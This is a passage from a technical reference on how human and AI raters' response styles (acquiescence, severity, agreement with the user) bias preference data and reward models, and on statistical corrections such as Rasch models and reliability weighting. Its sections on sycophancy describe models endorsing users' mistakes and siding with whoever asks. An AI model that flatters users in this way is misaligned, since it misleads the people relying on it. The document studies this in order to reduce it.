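The main drawback of reversed questions is that a rater who overlooks the word "worse" records the opposite of what they think. If one in ten raters does this, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.78 in the reversed half of the data. None of the studies discussed here tried this reversal on model answers.

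### Reversing a rubric item

Rating rubrics come closest to a survey's balanced scale, because they contain statements or yes-or-no questions. Reversing some of these items makes it possible to measure acquiescence and can cancel it, even when it varies with the text being rated. In the earlier example, a quarter of raters gave up on dense answers and clicked yes, which raised the share marked accurate from 60% to 70%.

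If the question is instead "Does this answer contain an error?", the careful raters say yes to 40% of dense answers and the raters who gave up always say yes, so only 45% pass. The average over both wordings is 57.5%, which turns the dense answers' undeserved lead of 0.44 logits into a deficit of 0.10. The deficit remains because, averaged over both wordings, the raters who gave up have the same effect as coin flips, which pull every pass rate toward 50%.

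Asking every rater both versions doubles the number of questions, and the versions may not be true opposites. For example, some raters may consider an answer neither harmful nor entirely safe. Even changes of wording that should preserve the meaning can alter ratings. In a small test by Ghafouri and colleagues, 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of equivalent prompts. Average ratings differed significantly for one pair, and two people's ratings changed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. A gap between an item and its reversal may therefore reflect the choice of words as well as acquiescence.

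### The same question from users with opposite beliefs

Mirrored prompts measure raters' bias toward answers that agree with the user. For example, one user thinks their sourdough rose for too long, another blames a weak starter, and raters compare the same two answers for each user. Suppose the starter is to blame, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds that raters choose the starter answer, and agreement adds 0.8 in favor of whichever answer matches the user's belief. Raters then choose the starter answer 79% of the time for the user who blames the starter (log-odds of 1.3) and 43% of the time for the other (−0.3). The average of the two log-odds is the quality gap of 0.5, and half their difference is the agreement bias of 0.8.

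Researchers already test finished language models in a similar way. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 pairs of posts about personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. In each pair, one post comes from a person the forum judged not at fault, and the other retells the story from the opposing side. A model counts as sycophantic if it absolves both narrators. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because the two verdicts contradict each other. But a model reluctant to blame anyone would also absolve both. Adding a version told by an outsider would help distinguish that reluctance from siding with the user.

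*SWAY* (2026) compares how much a model agrees with a stance when the prompt nudges it toward that stance and when the prompt nudges it away. A positive score means the model follows the nudge. On moral conflicts, average scores for six models ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet to 0.52 for Mistral. Scores were higher on a task that asked for preference judgments, from 0.25 for Claude Opus to 1.35 for Mistral. On debate questions, Claude Haiku scored slightly below zero, so overall it moved slightly away from the nudges.

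Using this design with raters doubles the number of judgments. It also requires questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. If one user wants bread quickly and another wants it sour, raters should prefer a different answer for each.

### Why balanced viewpoints still teach agreement

A survey combines the two halves of a balanced scale into one score, which in the sourdough example would be a quality gap of 0.5. A reward model instead learns a separate reward for each prompt, so it scores the starter answer 1.3 above the other answer for the user who believes the starter answer and 0.3 below it for the user who doesn't. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to tell each user what they already think.

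Shapira and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They measure raters' bias as the average log-odds in favour of the agreeing answer, which can be positive for users on both sides of an issue. A dataset with equal numbers of users on each side can therefore still teach a reward model that agreement is good. If nearly all users in the data held one view, though, the reward model might also learn to favour that view whoever was asking, and balance does help against this.

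Order swapping works because position isn't an input to the reward model. The direction of a rubric item isn't an input either, nor is whether the developer asked raters for the better or the worse answer. In each case, both halves of the data train the same reward, which ends up somewhere between them. But the user's belief is part of the prompt, so even when the data balances opposing beliefs, the reward model can fit each half separately.

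A developer could restore the cancellation by averaging the log-odds from the two mirrored prompts and training the reward model on a gap of 0.5 for both, or could delete the user's belief from the prompt before the reward model scores an answer. Both proposals are original to this reference, and none of the studies discussed here tested them. Deleting the belief means the score can't reflect whether an answer addresses the user's mistake. Indirect clues to the belief may also remain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

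Correcting the preference data may also achieve less than developers hope. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Sycophancy had reached at least 92% of its level after preference training by the end of instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons. These figures exclude the mirrored conflicts. All three families also used DPO or a similar method without a separate reward model, so the figures don't show how much sycophancy a reward model trained on biased raters' judgments would add.

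### Adding rewritten pairs to the training data

The closest published test of a balanced design on reward models varies the answers and keeps the user's belief fixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add a feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Because both versions are rewrites, the effects of rewriting itself don't distort the comparison. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs. The paper defined miscalibration as the share of pairs on which a reward model disagreed with the human majority.

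To reduce it, they took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither answer had the feature, and added the feature to the rejected answer only. These new pairs taught the models to disfavour the feature. The team used 500 new pairs for sycophancy and 750 to 1,000 for each of the other features. Average miscalibration across four reward models fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but results varied widely by feature.

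| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so the extra training did no obvious damage. The researchers do call that benchmark a coarse measure, however.

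For sycophancy, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models had already favoured the sycophantic versions less often than people did. Overcorrection can easily happen when the same kind of answer wins every new pair. For example, if answers with some feature win 600 of 1,000 otherwise equal pairs, the feature earns a bonus of 0.41. If the developer adds 500 pairs in which those answers always lose, they win only 40% overall and the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.41. Adding 500 pairs in which they win half the time would reduce the bonus only to 0.27, but balanced additions can't turn it into a penalty.

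Miscalibration is measured against human raters, so a reward model that exactly copies raters who favour agreement has zero miscalibration. The rise in miscalibration for sycophancy therefore shows only that the models matched the raters less closely. The rewriting instructions also asked for answers that validated the user and mirrored their language, so the experiment tested an agreeable manner more than endorsement of false beliefs.

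### Changing the preference question

Asking for the worse answer works as a reversal only if raters apply the same standard to both questions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested how wording affects that standard, though participants compared a vehicle's paths on a grid rather than doing language tasks. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

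Three groups of nine people judged the same pairs of paths. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The second group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to focus them on the points collected along the path. The third was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to make them consider how close the moves came to the best possible ones. Both new questions moved choices slightly in the intended direction, but only the effect of the question about immediate outcomes was statistically significant. Rewards learned from either new question led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control question.

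In a follow-up with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. Neither reworded question had a significant effect in the intended direction. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved choices toward the standard the other question was meant to encourage. Groups this small give only weak evidence about the size of any effect, but the results suggest that designers can't reliably predict how a new wording will affect choices.

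The word "worse" might similarly lead raters to look for faults, where "better" leads them to look for merits. Suppose answer A has both the better explanation and the only factual error. Raters might have good reasons to pick it as both better and worse, and the formula would wrongly count this as a pull toward A. A developer could check for misreading by including pairs in which one answer is a copy of the other with an error added. Careful raters should pick the original as better about as often as they pick the altered one as worse. If they do so on these pairs but not on ordinary ones, a change of standard is a more likely explanation than misreading.

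## Statistical corrections for rater differences

Statistical corrections estimate each rater's habits from the ratings, then adjust the ratings or the reward model's training to account for those habits. Unlike reversed questions and mirrored prompts, they don't change what raters see.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a general framework for this. They treat a label as the sum of four parts:

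label = truth + item difficulty + rater tendency + situational noise

Variation in ratings can be split into item difficulty, rater tendency and situational noise. Item difficulty is error that comes from the item itself, such as an ambiguous sentence. Rater tendency is a lasting habit such as strictness, and situational noise comes from passing states such as tiredness. For subjective tasks, a fourth part covers each rater's own stable reading of the item. Separating the parts requires several raters per item, many items per rater and preferably repeated judgments of the same item by the same rater.

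Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs, and reviewed everyone's labels two months later. When the consensus label counted as the truth, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 logits) than between people (0.30). When each person's own later verdict counted as the truth, error rates varied more between people (1.19) than between items (0.05). The amount of rater error to correct therefore depends on what the developer counts as the right answer.

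### Standardizing each rater's scores

The simplest correction expresses each score relative to the rater's other scores:

corrected score = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation works well for Ana and Ben, two imaginary raters who agreed on every pair but used the scale differently. Ana gave each preferred answer a 5 and the other a 2, while Ben gave them a 4 and a 3. Both averaged 3.5, with standard deviations of 1.5 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, so for both raters every preferred answer becomes +1 and every other answer −1.

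The developer needs only an identifier for each rater and enough scores from each to estimate that rater's mean. If a rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the mean is 0.22 points with 20 scores and 0.45 with five.

Standardizing each rater's scores distorts them when raters see answers of different quality. Suppose two perfectly accurate raters use a 1-to-7 scale. One scores answers from a strong chatbot, worth 4, 5 and 6, and the other scores answers from a weak chatbot, worth 2, 3 and 4. Standardizing turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The weak chatbot's 3 now ranks above the strong chatbot's 4, although the raw scores were right. Assigning answers to raters at random prevents this, as long as each rater scores enough answers.

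Standardizing also leaves in place any taste a rater has for some kind of answer.

### A random intercept for acquiescence

Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman (2006) proposed a model for questionnaires in which each respondent has a personal constant that raises or lowers all of their answers. Statisticians call it a random intercept. For a rubric on which raters agree or disagree with statements about an answer, the model would be:

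rating = m_i + λ_i·q_n + a_j + error

Here m_i is the usual level of agreement with statement i, q_n is the quality of answer n, and a_j is rater j's acquiescence. The weight λ_i is positive for "This answer is clear" and negative for "This answer is confusing". If every weight were positive, a rater who agreed a lot might be acquiescent or might have seen good answers, so the rubric needs some reversed statements.

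The balanced-scale formula makes the same correction with simple arithmetic but, unlike the random intercept, does not allow for noise. Suppose acquiescence has a variance of 0.25 across raters, each rating has an error variance of 1, and a rater's answers to a balanced set of statements run one point too high on average. The random-intercept model attributes only 0.5 points of that excess to acquiescence if the rater has given four ratings, and 0.91 points if the rater has given 40.

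The model assumes that a rater adds the same amount to every statement about every answer, so it would not detect raters who click yes only when an answer is dense and technical. It also measures each rater against the average rater, so any acquiescence that all raters share goes into m_i.

### Separating direction from extremity

Tree models, which Böckenholt described in 2012, break one rating into a series of smaller decisions. On a five-point agreement scale, the rater first decides whether to choose the midpoint, then whether to agree or disagree, and finally whether to choose the end of the scale. If the probabilities of choosing the midpoint, agreeing and going to the end are m, d and e, then:

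P(5) = (1 − m)·d·e

P(4) = (1 − m)·d·(1 − e)

P(3) = m

The formulas for scores of 2 and 1 replace d with 1 − d. If m is 0.2 and d is 0.7, a rater with an e of 0.3 has an average score of 3.42, and one with an e of 0.8 has an average of 3.58. The two raters agree equally often, so under the tree model, the whole 0.16 difference in their raw averages comes from extremity.

Preference strength fits this structure because a rater can decide which answer is better and then how strongly to say so. Ana and Ben would have the same estimates for direction but different ones for strength. To make these estimates, the developer needs many judgments from each rater, including enough at the midpoint and ends of the scale, and a way to separate raters' habits from the effects of which answers they happened to see.

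An extreme rating can reflect a large difference in quality or the rater's habit of using the ends of the scale, and it is hard to tell which. A developer who keeps only which answer the rater preferred loses the information that one answer was much better. Letting the extremity parameter e depend on the quality gap as well as the rater keeps that information, but the model must then estimate more from the same ratings. Neither approach corrects for a shared taste for confident answers, because that taste affects which answer raters prefer, and the correction doesn't change those preferences.

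### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers sometimes ask people to rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases, along with the question of interest. The ratings of these vignettes show how each person uses the scale. In a rating task, a few of the shared answers described earlier could serve the same purpose.

| Rater | Weak reference | Fair reference | Good reference | New answer | Position of the new answer |
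|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Between fair and good |
| Lenient | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | Between fair and good |

The two raters give the new answer raw scores of 3 and 6, but both place it between the same two references. With three references, an answer can fall in one of seven positions: equal to one of them, between two neighbours, or beyond either end.

The method assumes that raters apply the same standard to the references as to everything else and agree on how the references rank. If a rater gives the fair and good references the same score, the developer can't tell where another answer with that score belongs. A rater's scores on references about bread may also be a poor guide to how strictly they judge medical advice, so the developer may need a separate set of references for each subject.

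### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of the answers, the difficulty of the rubric items and the severity of the raters together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, propose using it on ratings of AI output, in this form:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

The left side is the log-odds that rater j gives score k instead of the score just below it. On the right, θ_n is the quality of answer n, δ_i is how hard it is to score well on item i, and ρ_j is the severity of rater j. The threshold τ_jk is the extra difficulty of reaching score k with rater j.

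Suppose an answer with quality 1 is rated on an item with difficulty 0.5, using a four-point scale whose thresholds for scores 2, 3 and 4 are −1, 0 and 1. For a strict rater with severity 0.5, the first three terms come to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5, or 0. Subtracting each threshold gives log-odds of 1, 0 and −1, so a 2 is 2.72 times as likely as a 1, a 3 is as likely as a 2, and a 4 is 0.37 times as likely as a 3. The middle column below shows the probabilities that fit these ratios and add up to 100%. The last column shows the probabilities for a lenient rater with severity −0.5.

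| Score | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 2% |
| 2 | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 37% | 41% |
| 4 | 13% | 41% |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Estimation works in reverse, from the rating to the quality. If the strict rater gives a 3, the quality that best explains that single rating is 1.66, compared with 0.66 if the lenient rater gives a 3.

The model can estimate severity only if different raters score some of the same answers. Suppose one team scores only the old chatbot's answers and another scores only the new one's. If we add 1 to the severity of every rater on the second team and 1 to the quality of every answer they scored, the additions cancel in the formula and all the probabilities stay the same. The data would therefore fit equally well whether the new chatbot was better or its raters were more lenient.

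One answer scored by both teams would resolve this in principle, but the estimate would be very imprecise. With the thresholds above and one rater from each team scoring every shared answer, the standard error of the difference in severity is about 1.6 logits with one shared answer and about 0.2 with 50. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per answer, with raters overlapping across the whole dataset.

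The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) note in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Their version lets raters differ in how sharply they tell good work from bad, lets consistency change over a session, and lets the previous item influence the next score. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* handles severity that changes from day to day, and its test data include raters who were told to grow steadily stricter or more lenient.

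Adding terms like these goes against the Rasch tradition, in which poor fit signals a problem with the questions or the raters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) defend this view in *Rating the Raters*, using the example of a hate speech dataset. Its creators found that the five options on an item about genocide didn't work as an orderly scale for human raters, so they reduced the options to two. A more flexible model might have fitted those ratings without exposing the problem.

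### OpenAI's summary ratings reanalysed

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had released from an early RLHF project. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, giving 6,312 ratings. The summaries came from 19 sources, which the paper calls policies. Most were language models trained in different ways, but one was human writers and another, Lead-3, copied each article's first three sentences.

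Agreement between raters was modest, ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy on 371 summaries with at least two raters. The measure corrects for chance and penalizes large differences most. The figures are low partly because raters often gave a 7. For accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

The correction changed which models ranked highest. By raw average, T5, which was trained on example summaries, ranked first, another model trained on examples ranked second, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback ranked third. A Rasch-type model without rater terms moved the human-feedback model up to second. Adding rater terms put the 6.7-billion-parameter model and a smaller human-feedback model above every other model and the human-written summaries. The researchers attribute this to harsh scoring, particularly by Rater 10, who also kept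 to the middle of the scale.

Fitting a separate Rasch model for each policy makes the rankings hard to trust. A Rasch scale has no natural zero, so each fit has to set one, often by making the raters' average severity zero. Suppose two policies both have a quality of 2. Raters with severities of −1, 0 and 1 score the first policy, but only the raters at 0 and 1 score the second. In the second fit, their severities become −0.5 and 0.5, and the policy's estimated quality falls to 1.5. The second policy looks worse because its raters were stricter, which is the error the correction was meant to remove.

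Separate scales need linking before anyone compares them. Sachdeva and Boudol shifted one scale until a shared item had the same difficulty on both. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe no such step. They tried a single model with a term for policy but couldn't estimate it. This is unsurprising because each summary belongs to one policy, so lowering the quality of all a policy's summaries would cancel out an increase in that policy's term. They could avoid the problem by fitting a single model with shared severities and no policy term, then averaging the estimated qualities by policy.

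The new ranking also calls for caution because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A strict rater should therefore have lowered every policy's average by a similar amount, which would have little effect on the raw ranking. The new ranking could be right, for example if some raters were harsh only toward certain policies, but differences between the 19 scales could also have produced it.

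The paper also contradicts itself about thresholds. It says that raters who avoid the ends of the scale have thresholds close together, then says that widely spread thresholds indicate central tendency. The second statement follows from the formula. In the strict rater's example above, thresholds of −3, 0 and 3 put 95% of scores on 2 and 3, while thresholds of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 put only 55% there. The researchers used the correct reading when they identified Rater 10, so the error doesn't affect that result, but a developer who followed the first statement would flag the wrong raters.

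### Essay scorers trained on corrected scores

A better ranking of existing models doesn't show that corrected labels would train a better model. The closest precedent comes from automated essay scoring. In *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, Uto and Okano collected ratings of 1,805 school essays from 38 untrained raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rater scored about 195 essays, and each essay had about four raters, with enough planned overlap to link the raters. Their scores correlated with the essays' original scores at 0.70 on average, with individual raters ranging from 0.37 to 0.81.

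The method first uses a rater model to estimate each essay's quality, then trains a neural network to predict that estimate instead of the raw score. To test it, the researchers picked one of each essay's scores at random, trained a network on the result, and repeated this ten times. Networks trained on corrected scores agreed with one another more closely than those trained on raw scores, for every type of network tested.

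Corrected scores made the trained model depend less on who rated each essay. But agreement between networks doesn't show that they became more accurate, since networks that gave every essay a 3 would also agree perfectly. The correction also had an advantage because the researchers had estimated the raters' habits from all four scores per essay.

Other essay-scoring studies have used simpler corrections. *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features* follows the same approach but corrects only severity, to keep the model simple. *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings* proposes removing essays with suspect scores from the training data, which avoids estimating a correction but leaves fewer essays for training.

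The benefit of these corrections should carry over most directly to reward models trained on scores, particularly if different raters scored different answers. It should be small for models trained on choices between two answers, because a rater's severity already cancels out when the same rater compares both.

### Rater sensitivity in preference data

For choices, the natural correction is to estimate each rater's sensitivity, b_j, along with the rewards in the Bradley-Terry model:

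P(rater j picks B) = σ(b_j(r_B − r_A))

As before, the choices reveal only the product of sensitivity and reward gap, so the developer has to fix the scale. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does so by requiring the weights on different parts of the reward to add up to 1. It also shows that the weights can be estimated separately only if the compared answers differ in enough ways. If the more accurate answer in every pair is also longer by a proportional amount, no number of choices can separate the weight on accuracy from the weight on length.

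*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses another version, in which a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise chooses at random. The versions are hard to tell apart on close pairs. At a reward gap of 1, a rater with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a rater with a q of 0.78 both pick the better answer 68% of the time. At a gap of 4, the first rater picks it 95% of the time and the second 88%. The developer therefore needs some easy pairs to learn whether a rater is unsure about close calls or careless about everything.

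### Weighting raters by reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested a related correction in training. The method assumes that every pair has one true verdict: the first answer, the second or a tie. For each rater, it estimates the probability of giving each verdict, depending on which verdict is true. It uses these probabilities to infer the true verdicts, then re-estimates the probabilities from those verdicts, and repeats both steps until both sets of estimates stop changing.

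The method then drops pairs whose inferred verdict is a tie and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The weighting is mild, since a 3–2 vote among five equally reliable raters still counts 58% as much as a unanimous one. Dropping ties has a larger effect, because the method infers ties for 29% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and 32% in NVIDIA's data, compared with about 12% under ordinary voting.

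The team added the correction to DPO and two similar methods, using two base models and both datasets. Results improved in 32 of 36 comparisons (15 of the improvements were statistically significant) and got worse in four. With Llama 3 and DPO on MultiPref, the win rate on Arena Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the pairs that raters had marked as least confident, instead of applying the correction, raised it to 45.2%, so about half of the gain didn't require modelling the raters.

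The correction helped most where ordinary training had made models worse. On NVIDIA's data, one method cut Llama 3's win rate on another benchmark from 31.6% to 12.3%, and the correction brought it back only to 25.6%. That dataset also lacks rater identifiers, so the team treated each judgment's position in the list as a separate rater. Gains on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that correcting for individual raters caused the improvement.

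### Allowing for flipped labels

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, correct pairs instead of people, so they don't need rater identifiers. They assume that a label starts out as the rater's true preference and then flips with a probability ε that depends on the pair. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, the corrected probability is:

(1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p)

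Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gives the recorded choice a 10% chance. The plain loss would pull the model toward that choice with a strength of 0.90, compared with 0.21 for the corrected loss. At an ε of 0.5 the label has no effect, and above that it pulls the model toward the other answer. A small model, trained alongside the main one, learns to estimate ε from features such as the lengths of the two answers.

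The table shows how often a one-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgments, picked the preferred answer in test pairs with unflipped labels.

| Training labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Flip-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% |

Flip-aware training did better with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, which suggests that the flips were easy to recognize. Xu and colleagues flipped every pair whose score, calculated from features of the answers, was above a cutoff, and their correction looked for the same kind of pattern. Real raters are unlikely to make mistakes so predictably. The result with no added flips is therefore more relevant to real data, and in that test flip-aware training beat the starting model no more often than ordinary DPO did (66.9% versus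 67.0%).

This experiment and the one on reliability weighting both trained language models directly on preferences, so neither measured the effect on a separate reward model.

### Why a shared bias remains

These methods estimate a rater's habits mostly by comparing that rater with others, so they treat a habit that all raters share as truth. In Chew and colleagues' equation, truth and item difficulty both depend only on the item, and the ratings determine only their sum. The same is true of the Rasch model. If all raters add 0.4 logits to answers that agree with the user, the model raises the estimated quality of those answers by 0.4 and fits the data perfectly. Mignemi and colleagues include a term for a rater's bias toward a particular item, but they assume these biases average zero, so the shared part still counts as quality.

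Xing proves that if each pair of answers can have its own bias, any set of quality scores fits the raters' choices equally well. For example, if raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, it might be better than the other answer by 0.41 log-odds with no bias, or worse by 0.5 with a bias of 0.91 in its favour.

Weighting raters by reliability can make a shared bias stronger. Suppose four of five raters always prefer the answer that endorses a user's mistake, and the fifth always prefers the correction. A plain Bradley-Terry model trained on all five votes learns a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of the mistake. The reliability method would probably infer that the majority is right every time, so all the training labels would favour the mistake and the gap could keep growing. It would also infer that the dissenting rater is unreliable and reduce their influence on other pairs.

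Flip-aware training has a similar problem. If raters choose an answer 74% of the time, their true preference for it could be 90% with a fifth of labels flipped, or 10% with four-fifths flipped, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which. The method's length features also don't record which answer is longer, so they can't represent a habit of favouring long answers.

To correct a bias that raters share, a developer needs information from outside the ratings. One source is pairs of answers that are designed to be equally good and differ only in whether they agree with the user. The developer can measure the bias from raters' choices on these pairs and use the result to set the penalty for agreement described earlier. However, someone still has to judge that the answers are equally good, and experts who share the raters' bias would build it into the pairs.

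## Language models as raters

AI judges now make many of the choices that reward models learn from. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which several judges compare two answers, the developer keeps the pairs on which enough of them agree, and the verdicts become training data for RLHF or DPO. These judges could still have human response styles because they learned from human writing, and often from human ratings, even though they don't get tired or have a supervisor to please.

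### Leaning toward yes or no

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 for acquiescence. The models did nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question had five wordings. For a contract clause, the neutral wording asked whether the clause was valid or void. Another asked only whether it was valid, and the other three began with "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" or "Do you disagree".

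In English, all five models answered no to the plain yes-or-no question of whether a clause was valid 31% to 203% more often than they had picked the second option in the neutral wording. Acquiescent models would instead have called more clauses valid when the question named only that option. Four of the five also answered no to the "disagree" question more often than they had picked the second option, although "no" now meant agreeing. Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no", whatever it means. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

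Braun's counts can also be read in another way, which is original to this reference. "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" work like a regular and a reversed item, so the percentages of yes answers to the two should add up to 100%. Half of any excess over 100% is a lean toward yes.

| Model (English tasks) | Chose option A in the neutral wording | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Lean toward yes |
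|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | +13 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | +10 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | +14 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | −1 point |

By this measure, four of the models lean toward yes and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. All five chose option A less often when the question named only that option than they did under the neutral wording, whether choosing it required a yes or a no. This looks more like a change in judgment than a response style. Option A always came first in the neutral wording, so a preference for the first option may have inflated its share there.

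Tests on later models also find that some lean toward yes and others toward no. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short logic questions with known answers, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. On questions without negation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 99% of the time when the answer was yes but only 65% of the time when it was no. GPT-5.4-mini leaned toward no (67% and 89%), while Claude Opus 4.7 was nearly even (89% and 87%).

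Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire with nearly equal numbers of regular and reversed items. They calculated how much of the variation between respondents came from a lean toward one end of the scale:

share due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

Here ρ is the correlation, across respondents, between the average raw answers to regular and reversed items. If people differ mainly in how anxious they are, those who agree that they worry will disagree that they stay calm, and ρ is negative. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people, which gives a share of 9%, and +0.68 among the models, which gives 84%. Some models leaned toward the top of the scale and others toward the bottom, so Meyer and colleagues don't think acquiescence or sycophancy explains the result.

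The 84% share can be this high without the bias being very large, because the models had similar estimated personalities, which contributed little to the differences between them. The ten proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on two of the five traits and was about double on two others. A model's responses to personality questions, such as whether it likes parties, may also be a poor guide to how it judges answers on unrelated topics.

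A judge's bias can also come from example verdicts that a developer includes in its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that a judge given mostly positive examples accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on another, 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. With mostly negative examples, it stayed within 2.5 points of the consensus. Only one set of examples was mostly positive, though, so something else about that set could have caused the higher acceptance rates.

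If a developer knows how often a judge accepts good answers and how often it accepts bad ones, simple arithmetic can correct the judge's overall acceptance rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates from answers that people have also labelled. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 75% of bad ones. If it accepts 84% of a new batch, the share of good answers is (0.84 − 0.75) / (0.90 − 0.75), or 60%. The 75% figure is plausible, since *Catching One in Five* (2026) cites research in which judges correctly rejected fewer than a quarter of bad outputs. But the correction doesn't identify which accepted answers are bad, so it can't fix the individual labels that a reward model learns from.

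### Narrow scales and strict judges

Models seem to avoid the ends of rating scales, at least when they play survey respondents. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a workplace questionnaire using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. A simulated person's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real person's. In a related audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), people chose the ends of the scale 27% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini chose them 2.4% of the time. If a model judge compresses all its scores equally, the gaps between rewards shrink but their order stays the same.

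Severity varies much more between AI judges than between trained human raters. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting data, then had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the most lenient and strictest judges ranged from 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. On the Portuguese essays, all 12 judges correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would not have noticed its severity.

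A judge's severity cancels out when it scores both answers, but a new version of the same model can differ in severity. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores. The move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points on average. Switching versions halfway through a project therefore creates the same problem as having strict and lenient raters score different answers.

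Scoring 20 fixed essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably. Calibrating each judge by subtracting its average error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, helped less. It reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which asking the same judge again doesn't fix either. Nine of the 12 judges were consistent enough that a single score reached 0.80 on a reliability scale from 0 to 1, but on three of the four English sets even the best judge was less accurate than a second trained person.

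Sunkavalli also measured halo, in which a general impression of an essay affects its scores for separate qualities such as grammar and argument. The planned comparison suggested that judges had more halo than people, but the two groups scored different essays. A later check, in which both scored the same English essays, suggested that judges had less, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the halo in six cheaper judges. Halo makes the separate scores less informative, so the extra calls may be worthwhile for a reward built from a rubric.

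### Hate speech on a human scale

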